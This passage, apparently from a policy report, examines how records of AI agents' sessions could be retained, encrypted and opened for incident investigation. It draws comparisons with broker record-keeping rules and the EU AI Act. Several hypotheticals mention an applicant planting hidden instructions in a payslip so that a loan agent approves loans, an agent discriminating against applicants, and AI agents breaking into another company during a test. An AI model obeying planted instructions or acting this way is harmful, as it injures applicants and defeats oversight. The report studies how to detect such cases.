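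Even so, a chatbot differs from a messaging service because, as *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* observes, the provider is a party to the conversation. Phone companies are not held responsible for what callers tell each other, but Meta's assistant writes one side of every chat. If what it wrote contributed to someone's death, the family would have a stronger claim to see it than the police have to hear a private call between two people.

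That is a good reason to want a record, though not necessarily one that Meta or a government can open. The phone could save the conversation, encrypted with a key that never leaves the device. An investigator would then need the phone itself, the kind of access on which the Carnegie group found most common ground. A thief would have to steal phones one by one. The record would be lost if the user deleted it or the phone broke, and a user who had planned a crime would probably delete it. The record would still often be enough for a family trying to learn what an assistant told a relative.

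### One incident or everyone's conversations

Clipper's designers had wiretaps in mind, which record whatever a suspect says from then on and so require continuing access. An incident investigator is looking into a past event and usually needs sessions from a known period. Once the investigator has copied them, nobody needs further access. An order that also covered the bank agent's future sessions would amount to a wiretap, even if the police called it an investigation.

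A search limited to past records can still be broad. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes the reverse-prompt warrant, which names no suspect and seeks the identity of anyone who entered a given prompt. To comply, the company has to search the conversations of people who are not suspected of anything. Separate session keys make such a search difficult, because the key holders would have to decrypt every session to find the few that match.

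They would also make useful searches harder, such as a search for other firms that had received the same planted invoice as the bank. Software in protected hardware could run the search and report only the matches. But the same software could just as easily find everyone who had asked a chatbot how to leave a violent husband or report an employer.

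## Outside custodians in financial record-keeping

US securities regulators can demand a brokerage firm's business records without a court order, but they don't hold keys to its files. The firm keeps the records, and the rules require that someone be able to provide a readable copy. Until 2023, a firm that kept its records only in electronic form also needed a "designated third party", an outsider who could retrieve the records if the firm did not. An escrow agent would do much the same job for an AI log.

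### What brokers have to keep

The main rule is Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4, which dates from 1948. Its current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. The rule would not cover the hypothetical bank's ordinary business, but it would cover a brokerage arm, so suppose the payments agent works there.

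| Record | How long the firm must keep it |
|---|---|
| Daily trade records and ledgers | Six years |
| Messages sent and received about the firm's "business as such", including internal memos | Three years |
| Terms of a customer's account | Six years after the account closes |
| Reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts | 18 months |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm and any successor |

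Trade records and messages must be easily accessible for the first two years. A firm that leaves the business must still keep its records until these periods end.

A firm may rerun its reports on unusual activity instead of storing them. If it has changed its computer system and can no longer reproduce a report in the original format, it must explain each change that affected the report. AI investigators would want a similar explanation after a model update, and the change logs that Ezell and colleagues proposed would supply one.

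### Write-once storage and audit trails

Until 2023, firms had to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that firms generally kept these archives apart from their everyday systems, which change with every transaction.

The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) introduced an alternative that lets a firm's staff change or delete a record if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show what changed, when and, where applicable, who changed it, and must let the firm re-create the original. Under either option, the firm needs a backup system or another way to keep the records accessible.

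Neither the audit-trail option nor write-once storage requires the firm to leave digests with an outside party, so a regulator has to trust the firm's own audit trail. Write-once storage requires less trust, but the firm still controls what goes into it.

### The designated third party

The designated third party had to be able to access and download the firm's electronic records. It filed a written promise with the firm's examining authority to produce records in readable form if the firm failed to do so after reasonable notice. For most brokers, that authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body.

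Brokers told the SEC that the requirement to give an outsider this access was outdated and that it "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". In 2021 the SEC proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the firm.

Some commenters defended the requirement for an outside custodian. NCC Group, a security company, argued that independent access to the records gives brokers a reason to cooperate from the start. A compliance company called 17a-4, LLC, said its role was valuable mainly because it regularly brought clients' compliance and technology staff together to review how the firm stored records and handled legal holds. The company had a business interest in keeping the requirement, but the benefit is plausible. IACR's lost election key shows the risk of not checking that access still works.

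The SEC decided to let each firm choose between a third party and an executive. It reasoned that some firms would prefer to keep the job in-house for security, while others would be comfortable with an outsider's security and might already use the same company to store records. These reasons make sense for an honest firm, but a firm that expects to obstruct an investigation can now choose the executive, so a third party is most likely to be missing where an investigator would need one.

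The named executive must belong to senior management and be able to provide the records personally or through a specialist on the firm's staff. The executive can appoint up to two deputies and three specialists but remains responsible for the promise. SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokers and investment banks, objected that nobody senior in a large firm could know every password and every place records might be. The SEC replied that the firm should have a document listing those places, and that specialists could supply the passwords. Such a list would also help in an AI investigation, because an agent's traces may be spread across several systems. Naming an executive also makes it harder for a firm to claim that nobody was responsible, though the executive still works for the firm under investigation.

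Under the old rules, a firm could place in escrow the file formats, source code and documentation needed to read its archive, instead of promising to supply them itself. The SEC dropped this option in 2022 after receiving no comments on the proposal to do so, which suggests that few firms cared about it.

### What storage firms and cloud providers promise

A separate part of the rule, adopted in 1977, covers outside companies that store a broker's records. The SEC had found that records sometimes became unavailable when a broker was in financial trouble, and it wanted to prevent these companies from withholding them over unpaid fees. The companies therefore had to promise to let the SEC examine the records and to supply complete copies.

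Cloud providers said they could not make this promise, because their customers often encrypt the records and only the customers can read them. The SEC accepted the point but noted that a cloud provider can still block access to the records. Since 2023 a provider has been able to make a narrower promise, in which it acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and agrees to help the SEC reach them "within its ability" and not to obstruct access. It makes the same commitment to a trustee who liquidates a failed broker.

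A provider can make the narrower promise only if the broker can access its records without the provider's help. If the provider has to decrypt them first, it must make the traditional promise and supply readable copies. Each company's duty thus matches what it can do. Under the same test, an AI company that stores a log in its own systems and decrypts it for the customer would owe investigators readable copies. A cloud firm that stores a log encrypted with a bank's own key would only have to preserve the files and not impede access to them.

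| Arrangement | Who can decrypt | What a regulator can do if the broker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Named executive | The executive or the firm's specialists | Hold the executive to the promise |
| Designated third party | The firm and the third party | Get a copy from the third party |
| Storage company that controls access | The storage company, and usually the firm | Get a copy from the storage company |
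| Cloud provider storing files that the broker encrypted | Usually the broker, plus any designated third party | Stop the provider from blocking access, but not make it decrypt |

Rule 17a-4 does not mention encryption keys, but anyone who promises a readable copy of the records must be able to decrypt them. A broker that uses a cloud provider still needs an executive or a designated third party to make that promise.

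FINRA had found contracts that let storage companies discard a broker's records if the broker stopped paying. The SEC stated that such terms conflict with its record-keeping rule, and that a company that deletes records under them may be liable for helping the broker break the rule. A similar rule for AI logs would protect the files when a storage company's customer becomes insolvent, but it would not protect the key needed to read them.

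In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), the industry group SIFMA asked the SEC to abolish the storage companies' promises. SIFMA wrote that some cloud providers still refuse to make them, and that the SEC has "rarely—if ever" used one to get a broker's documents. Rare use is weak evidence that the promises are useless, because a promise that persuades brokers to cooperate would also go unused. It is equally hard to show that they work. SIFMA also asked the SEC to review how often it has relied on them, which would at least test the industry's impression that it rarely does.

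### Fines for missing messages

Between 2021 and 2024 the SEC took action against 77 brokers over business messages that staff sent by private text or unmonitored apps such as WhatsApp, according to a FINRA count reported in Investment Executive's *Fitting securities rules for modern tech*. SIFMA counts more than 90 cases and over $2.2 billion in penalties. SIFMA is a critic of the campaign, but its figures show how forcefully the regulator enforced a duty that brokers already knew about.

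Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during the campaign, defended it by arguing that records help firms control risk. His successor, Paul Atkins, has said that some record-keeping cases consumed resources out of proportion to any harm to investors, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 must know tips for compliant texting* (2025). Two SEC commissioners had also pointed out that the settlements revealed no violations beyond the record-keeping rules and other administrative matters. But any evidence of worse conduct might have been in the messages the firms failed to keep.

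FINRA has continued to bring cases, increasingly against individuals. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, FINRA fined and suspended a former Wells Fargo Advisors broker for using unapproved channels and deleting the evidence, and in 2026 it barred another person from the industry.

AI logs can also miss what employees do on personal accounts. A clerk who pastes the bank's reconciliation file into a personal chatbot account leaves no entry in the bank's log, however securely the bank stores it. If licensed firms with compliance departments struggled to capture their employees' messages, a small business with neither a license nor a compliance department will probably miss much of its employees' AI use.

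Article 16(7) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders, even if no trade follows. Firms must take reasonable steps to stop staff from using private equipment that the firm cannot record. They must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

MiFID II also requires firms to warn clients about the recording and to give them a copy on request. Rule 17a-4 gives regulators access to records but gives customers no right to a copy. For AI logs, such a right would help a customer who suspects that an agent mishandled an order, but not someone whose data merely appeared in another person's session.

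### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The records above stay with individual firms, which makes it difficult to investigate events that involve many of them. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, nearly $1 trillion in US stock market value briefly disappeared. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build one central store of trading data, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, traces the CAT to the crash. The SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains that before the CAT, regulators had to piece together trading across markets, which was slow and prone to error.

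The store was originally meant to identify the customer behind each trade. The SEC cut this back in stages:

- In 2020 it exempted brokers from reporting actual social security numbers and full birth dates. They reported a transformed version of the number and the year of birth instead.
- In February 2025 it also exempted them from reporting people's names, addresses and birth years. Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting* notes that they must still report the transformed number.
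- By August 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, the SEC had eliminated the reporting of personally identifiable information.

The SEC's reason for removing personally identifiable information from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2025 was that thieves who broke into the database could use it to impersonate customers and get into their accounts, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025). The CAT also drew complaints about its cost. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of about $249 million, according to a March 2026 SEC order.

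Custody may now move to the regulator. Atkins has told his staff to draft a rule under which brokers and exchanges would report to the SEC or a body it chooses, with a transition lasting until late 2027. SIFMA supports this change in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, which criticises the current system's governance and its privacy and data risks. Better Markets urges the SEC not to dismantle the system any further.

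Removing names from the CAT did not stop regulators from identifying traders. They can still use the transformed number to link one person's trades at different brokers, and the brokers keep names and addresses in their own account records. A regulator who spots a suspicious pattern can ask the broker who is behind it.

Personal details would be much harder to strip from a central store of AI logs than from trading records. A trade record is still informative without the trader's name, but the text of a conversation often identifies the user, and the log is of little use without it. A regulator could more safely hold only session times, model versions and digests, and request the text from the companies when investigating an incident. The records it held would help show whether several firms' agents began to misbehave after the same update, but would seldom reveal why.

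### Whether AI prompts count as records

Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) cites a June KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were already piloting AI agents. But the law firm noted in July that neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether a prompt or its output is a record that brokers must keep.

FINRA's annual oversight report, published in December 2025, confirmed that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report is much more specific about monitoring than the previous year's. It mentions reviewing prompts and outputs over time, logging them, and tracking which model version the firm used.

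Archive Intel, a vendor that writes about compliance archives, points out that the report only lists storing logs "for accountability and troubleshooting" among practices that firms may want to consider, though some commentators took it as a new duty to keep prompts. Firms already have to keep an email that an employee drafts with AI, as they would any other email. It is unclear whether they must also keep what led up to it, such as the prompts.

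Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find compelling arguments both for treating a prompt as a mere software command, like a search in a spreadsheet, and for treating it as something like a message or an internal memo. They advise cautious brokers to limit business use of AI to approved platforms that preserve both prompts and outputs.

SIFMA wants the SEC to exclude all AI inputs and outputs, because they are not communications between people. It has since submitted survey data on what it calls massive over-retention under the current rules, though its *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) describes the surveys as small and informal.

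Under the current rule, the bank's brokerage arm would probably have to keep the misdirected email for three years as a message about its business. The rule might or might not cover the clerk's prompt and the agent's memory entry. SIFMA's draft would exclude the prompt and the agent's outputs. It would also limit the outside messages that firms must keep to those exchanged with customers, prospective customers and other brokers, and the stranger who received the file was none of these. The firm might then have no duty under this rule to keep any record of the accident. SIFMA stresses that firms would still have to supervise their staff and could keep more records, but keeping them would be the firm's choice.

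ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC planned two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither was public by early December.

### What would work for AI logs

The financial model fits AI logs best when the customer is itself a regulated financial firm, a case for which the EU AI Act has a special rule. Regulators already examine such firms routinely and can fine them or bar their executives from the industry, which gives an executive some reason to keep a promise. The US has only a few thousand broker-dealers, but no agency could examine every business that uses an AI agent, and most of those businesses hold no licence that a regulator could revoke.

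The storage companies' promises would also work well for AI logs, because AI companies and cloud providers are far fewer than their customers. A law or contract could forbid these companies to delete a log over unpaid fees or to block an authorised investigator. It could also require whichever company can decrypt the log to supply a readable copy. The first two duties need no new key and create no new store of data. Naming an executive who has a list of every place where logs are kept would also cost an AI company little.

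A designated third party would be more useful for AI logs than for trading records, because there is often no second record of what an agent did. The brokers' security objection would also be stronger, since the outsider could read everything in the log. The bank could answer most of that objection by keeping its own key for daily use and splitting a second key between the outsider and the supervisor, who could then open a session only together. They would need to test their access regularly with harmless entries, because the bank's software might stop encrypting data keys for them without anyone noticing.

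Long retention and inspection on demand are much harder to justify for consumer chatbots. A broker's employees write on the firm's behalf and can expect the firm to keep their messages, but someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a marriage is not conducting regulated business. Keeping every such conversation for three years, and letting officials inspect it without suspecting wrongdoing, would create the kind of store that Abelson and colleagues warned about. Many chats contain far more than the names, addresses and birth years that the SEC decided were too dangerous to collect centrally.

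Financial rules also rely on the regulator to act for people who were harmed. This can help the supplier's employee whose details were in the bank's file, because the regulator can demand the log without her having to prove what it contains. But she cannot make the regulator take up her case, and neither Rule 17a-4 nor MiFID II's right to a copy lets her obtain the log herself.

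## Logging and access duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends record-keeping duties beyond licensed firms such as brokers to many other organisations that supply or use AI. It sets rules on who must keep a log, for how long, and which authorities may ask to see it, but not on who holds the key.

Most of the Act's duties fall on "providers" and "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

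### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

The Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law covers, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or judging whether people can repay a loan.

Sending a reconciliation file to an auditor is not on that list, so the hypothetical bank's payments agent is probably not high-risk, and the log rules would not cover the misdirected email. They would also not cover most office agents and general chatbots, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, and access to mail and payments does not make an agent high-risk. To see how the Act applies to a log, suppose the bank uses the same AI company's model to run a second agent that assesses loan applications.

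The Act does not yet require a log for that agent either. The log rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
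| Incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73), market surveillance (Article 74), and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging, retention and access (Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26) for the purposes in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same four articles for high-risk products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to report serious incidents therefore began 16 months before anyone has to keep the logs that might explain them. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a provider could claim that no system is legally high-risk yet and that it has nothing to report.

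If the bank puts its loan agent into service before 2 December 2027, the log rules will apply only after a significant change to the agent's design. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, and few companies will want to run a 2027 model for long. But a private firm with a simple, rarely updated system could avoid the rules indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

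### When the AI company is not the provider

The AI company that runs the model is not necessarily the provider of the loan agent. It depends on who built the agent.

| How the bank got its loan agent | Provider of the agent | Likely supervisor of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The bank built it on the AI company's model | The bank | Financial supervisor |
| A software firm built it on the AI company's model | The software firm | Financial supervisor |
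| The AI company built it on its own model | The AI company | AI Office |

The bank is the deployer in each case, and its financial supervisor still oversees its use of the agent. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most systems built by the same company as the underlying model, or by a related company.

If the bank or the software firm built the agent, the AI company has supplied only a model, and the high-risk rules do not require the company to keep a log. But its servers might hold the only copy of the assembled context or the model's full reasoning.

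Article 25(4) partly remedies this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. A software firm could use the agreement to require the AI company to keep its part of the log, but the article does not mention logs, and a small firm may have little bargaining power with a large AI company.

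### What the log has to contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

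The loan agent's provider might record the time, model version and result of each assessment and argue that this is enough. Such a log would show when the agent began to approve unusual loans, but not that an applicant had uploaded a payslip with hidden instructions to approve the loan. To find that out, an investigator would need the full inputs that Ezell and colleagues wanted companies to retain.

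Technical standards should supply the missing detail. Once an official EU standard appears, a provider that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding duty (Data Protection Report, 2026). European standards bodies planned to use ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, for this purpose. In July 2026 the Omnibus still described the standards for high-risk systems as delayed. The logging standard could matter more to investigators than Article 12, since many providers will record little more than the presumption requires.

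Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but this gives little protection against an employee who has permission to edit the log.

### "Under their control"

Article 19, quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty, with the same limit. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires, so the bank may have to keep its loan agent's log for much longer than six months.

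The Act does not define control. Suppose the AI company built the loan agent and stores its log, but the bank holds the only key. The AI company can delete the files but not read them. The bank can read them, but only if the AI company hands them over. "Control" could then mean any of the following:

- If it means possession of the files, the duty to keep the log falls on the AI company.
- If it means the ability to read them, the duty falls on the bank.
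- If it means a legal or practical ability to obtain or preserve them, both firms probably have the duty.

The broadest meaning fits a record-keeping duty best. Otherwise a bank could escape the duty by storing its log with a cloud firm, which would have no duty to keep it because it is neither provider nor deployer. But a provider facing a fine would surely argue for a narrower meaning, and the wording leaves some room for that argument.

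A provider seems to have no duty under Article 19 if it designs its system so that it has no access to the logs. If the log goes straight to the customer's own cloud account and the provider has no copy, no key and no right to either, the log is not under the provider's control on any ordinary reading. Customers may want this arrangement for the same reasons they ask for zero data retention.

The provider still could not sell the system without a recording function, because Article 12 applies no matter who holds the log. Article 72 would also require it to monitor the system after the sale, and Article 73 would require it to investigate serious incidents. Without a log of its own, it would need the deployer's help with both.

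The deployer's duty fills the gap when the deployer is a competent business that stores the complete log itself. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The gap remains if the missing evidence belongs to someone whom neither duty covers. An AI company that supplies only the model may return encrypted reasoning that the bank can store but not read. A credit agency that the loan agent consults has its own log, which neither the provider nor the bank controls. And if a company sells a high-risk medical device for private use at home and has designed it so that the company cannot access the log, nobody has to keep that log, because the patient is not a deployer in the legal sense.

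The Commission may clarify the phrase in guidelines, which the Omnibus now requires it to issue on Article 26. These will influence how the phrase is interpreted but will not settle its meaning. In its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, the European Commission (2026) notes that guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

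### How authorities get access

Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority access to logs on reasoned request, but only to logs under the provider's control, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*. Article 21 does not bind deployers, but Article 26 requires them to cooperate with authorities.

Article 74 gives national authorities broader powers by applying the EU's general law on product inspections to AI. They can require providers and deployers to supply relevant documents and data, and can inspect their premises without notice. They can also see a provider's documentation and training data, but can demand its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. The financial supervisor could therefore demand the loan agent's log directly from the bank.

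The Omnibus describes the AI Office's powers in more detail. The Office can make a simple request, which a company may decline but must not answer misleadingly, or issue a binding decision. For systems under its supervision it can also:

- enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records in any medium and seal rooms or files during the inspection;
- order the company to give access to its AI systems and explain them;
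- order the company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary;
- appoint independent experts and auditors.

It can fine a company for not complying and impose daily penalties for delay of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income. These powers are strong compared with the subpoenas that attorneys general have used in the United States. But inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest American AI companies may keep the relevant servers and staff elsewhere.

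The retention order may be the most useful power in an incident investigation, because it can stop routine deletion before anyone has decided which sessions matter. The Omnibus gives the AI Office this power in addition to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority. The Act gives national authorities no equally explicit power, though national law might. If the loan agent came from a software firm, the financial supervisor would probably have to copy the log quickly or rely on banking law to preserve it.

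Under Article 78, authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must store it securely, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The Omnibus adds that the AI Office may use information collected under its new powers only for the purposes of the Act. These limits should reassure a company that its log will not pass straight to the police or a rival, but they also limit what injured people gain from an official investigation. Someone whom the loan agent wrongly rejected can complain to an authority and can ask the bank to explain the agent's role in the decision, but the Act does not entitle her to the log in either case.

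Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus preserves any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly.

### Reporting a serious incident

Suppose the bank discovers that its loan agent, bought from a software firm, has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. Under Article 26, the bank must immediately tell the software firm and then the authorities.

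artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the provider's deadlines. The software firm must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from when either firm becomes aware of the incident. If the bank waits ten days before telling it, the software firm may have only five days left. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

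The software firm may need the bank's log to find the cause, so the deadlines give it a reason to agree on access in advance. The firm can also file an incomplete report and finish it later.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule would have helped the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, where the provider had already updated the model.

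The protection is weak, however. The provider must inform the authorities but does not need their permission, so it could change the system an hour after notifying them. A company might also argue that an urgent repair is not an "investigation". The authority has seven days after the report to take appropriate measures, and the original version may be gone by then. Article 73 also does not extend the retention period for the log. If the relevant entries are nearly six months old when the firms report the incident, the ordinary rule would still allow the firms to delete them unless an authority or another legal duty prevented it.

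The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 on reporting serious incidents. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, almost two months late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Consultation on the draft closed in November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

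### What counts as serious

An incident is "serious" under the Act if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized many of these terms as undefined or vague. For example, the Act does not state how much damage makes harm to property serious. The wording on fundamental rights is especially open because, unlike the other three categories, it does not contain the word "serious". Read literally, it covers a single discriminatory loan rejection. Companies have reason to fear a large number of trivial reports. But a rule that covered only large-scale discrimination would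 let a provider wait until the harm had spread, when the earliest logs might be gone.

The definition also fits cyberattacks by AI agents poorly. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

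The Act's wording provides arguments for both positions. Its list of harms does not include a break-in at another company, and it excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, which could apply because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. But a break-in that exposes personal data could infringe EU data protection law, and the exclusion would not obviously cover a model already on sale. The doubt matters for logs because an AI company that sees no duty to report an incident has less reason to preserve the evidence.

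### General-purpose models

The AI company has separate duties for the general-purpose model itself, meaning a model that can perform many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a company has used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model.

Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these reports (European Commission, 2025), but the Commission has published a separate template for them and has stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

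Article 55 does not require companies to keep interaction logs, and it sets no retention period. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined. Its incident-reporting deadlines largely match those in Article 73, but it adds one for cyber incidents.

| Incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
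|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm on the Act's list | 15 days | 15 days |

Signatories promise to document the chain of events and the cause, including any relevant inputs and outputs that are available. They also promise to keep this documentation for at least five years after the incident or after writing it, whichever is later.

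That file contains what the company chose to extract from the log. The promise also applies only after the company has recognised an incident, and it does not require the company to keep ordinary conversations in case one turns out to matter. A company that had already discarded the relevant sessions could fulfil the promise and still have almost no records to provide.

The AI Office can ask a general-purpose model's provider for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with or without outside experts. It can demand access to the model through the provider's software interface, or to the source code. Such tests could show whether the model tends to follow hidden instructions, but not whether it did so in the bank's case.

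A national supervisor that cannot get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. According to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 75*, the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This may be the supervisor's best route to evidence held by a company that only supplied the model, although the article does not mention customers' sessions.

The Commission has begun to ask about particular incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

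### No rule on keys

Neither the original Act nor the Omnibus requires anyone to hold, share or deposit a decryption key, and no article provides for key escrow or an independent custodian of logs. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, mentions encryption as a way to protect personal data. The outside experts the AI Office appoints can examine evidence once the Office has obtained it, but they do not hold a copy beforehand.

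The Act is therefore compatible in principle with every arrangement for holding keys that is in use or under discussion, but it does not encourage companies to split a key with a supervisor.

The omission makes the duties less certain. If the bank's managers revoked the key to the loan agent's log, they might claim to have kept the log for the required six months because every file still existed. A court would probably reject that claim, since an unreadable record serves none of the purposes in Article 12. A provider that answered an Article 21 request with ciphertext would face a similar objection if it had the key, but a provider without the key could reply that it had given all the access it could.

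US brokers can't make this argument as easily because their rules require someone to promise to provide a readable copy. The EU could adopt the same idea without specifying who holds the keys. Its logging standard could require whoever keeps a log to be able to decrypt it throughout the retention period, and to test that ability regularly. The Commission's guidelines on Article 26 could recommend the same to deployers.

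### Six months and the GDPR

Keeping logs for six months may be too short for harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an employer's recruitment system begins to mark down older applicants after an update in January, and someone notices the pattern in mid-September. An employer that keeps logs only for the six-month minimum will have deleted everything from before mid-March, including the first decisions after the update and any earlier ones to compare them with.

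Other periods in the Act are much longer than the six-month minimum for logs. Providers must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, and the AI Office can generally impose penalties for up to five years after an infringement ends. An investigator could therefore have the system's design documents and the power to punish a breach, but no record of what the system did. Companies must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which may mean more than six months for recruitment or lending, where patterns take time to emerge. Each company chooses that period itself, though an authority may later disagree.

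By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to minimise the personal data they process, forbids them to keep it for longer than necessary, and lets people ask them to erase it. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act allow exceptions to the six-month minimum where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that the law requires it to keep. The most sensible reading is that an applicant cannot force the bank to erase the loan agent's log during the required period, because the GDPR sets no shorter general deadline. After that, the bank needs another justification for keeping the data, such as a pending legal claim.

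The more serious conflict is over what gets logged. Article 12 does not explicitly require logs to include full prompts and outputs, so a cautious privacy lawyer could advise a company to leave them out. Investigators would then lack the text that shows why the system failed.

Encryption could ease the conflict. The GDPR names it as a suitable security measure, and a company could argue more convincingly for a long retention period if nobody could open the log without a second key holder. For example, staff could have direct access for six months, after which the company and an outside custodian would have to decrypt the log together. The log would still contain personal data, so the company would still need a good reason to keep it.

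The GDPR also covers cases outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, including the payments agent's misdirected email. The bank would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, and the authority could demand relevant records from the bank. The supplier's employee whose details were in the file could ask the bank for a copy of her personal data, even though she has no contract with it. She might not receive the prompts and tool calls that would explain the mistake.

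## Who may open a log after an incident, and on what terms

Somebody has to decide which events justify opening a log, who can authorise that, how much to open, whom to tell, what the investigator may do with the contents, and who checks the investigator. The EU AI Act covers parts of this for high-risk systems, but no AI law covers all of it. Aviation has had longer to work out answers, because airliners have carried cockpit voice recorders since the 1960s.

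### How air accident investigators handle a cockpit recording

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international rules for air accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and requires investigations to be separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability. Countries must keep cockpit audio recordings from the public. They may release them for a purpose other than the investigation, such as a prosecution, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

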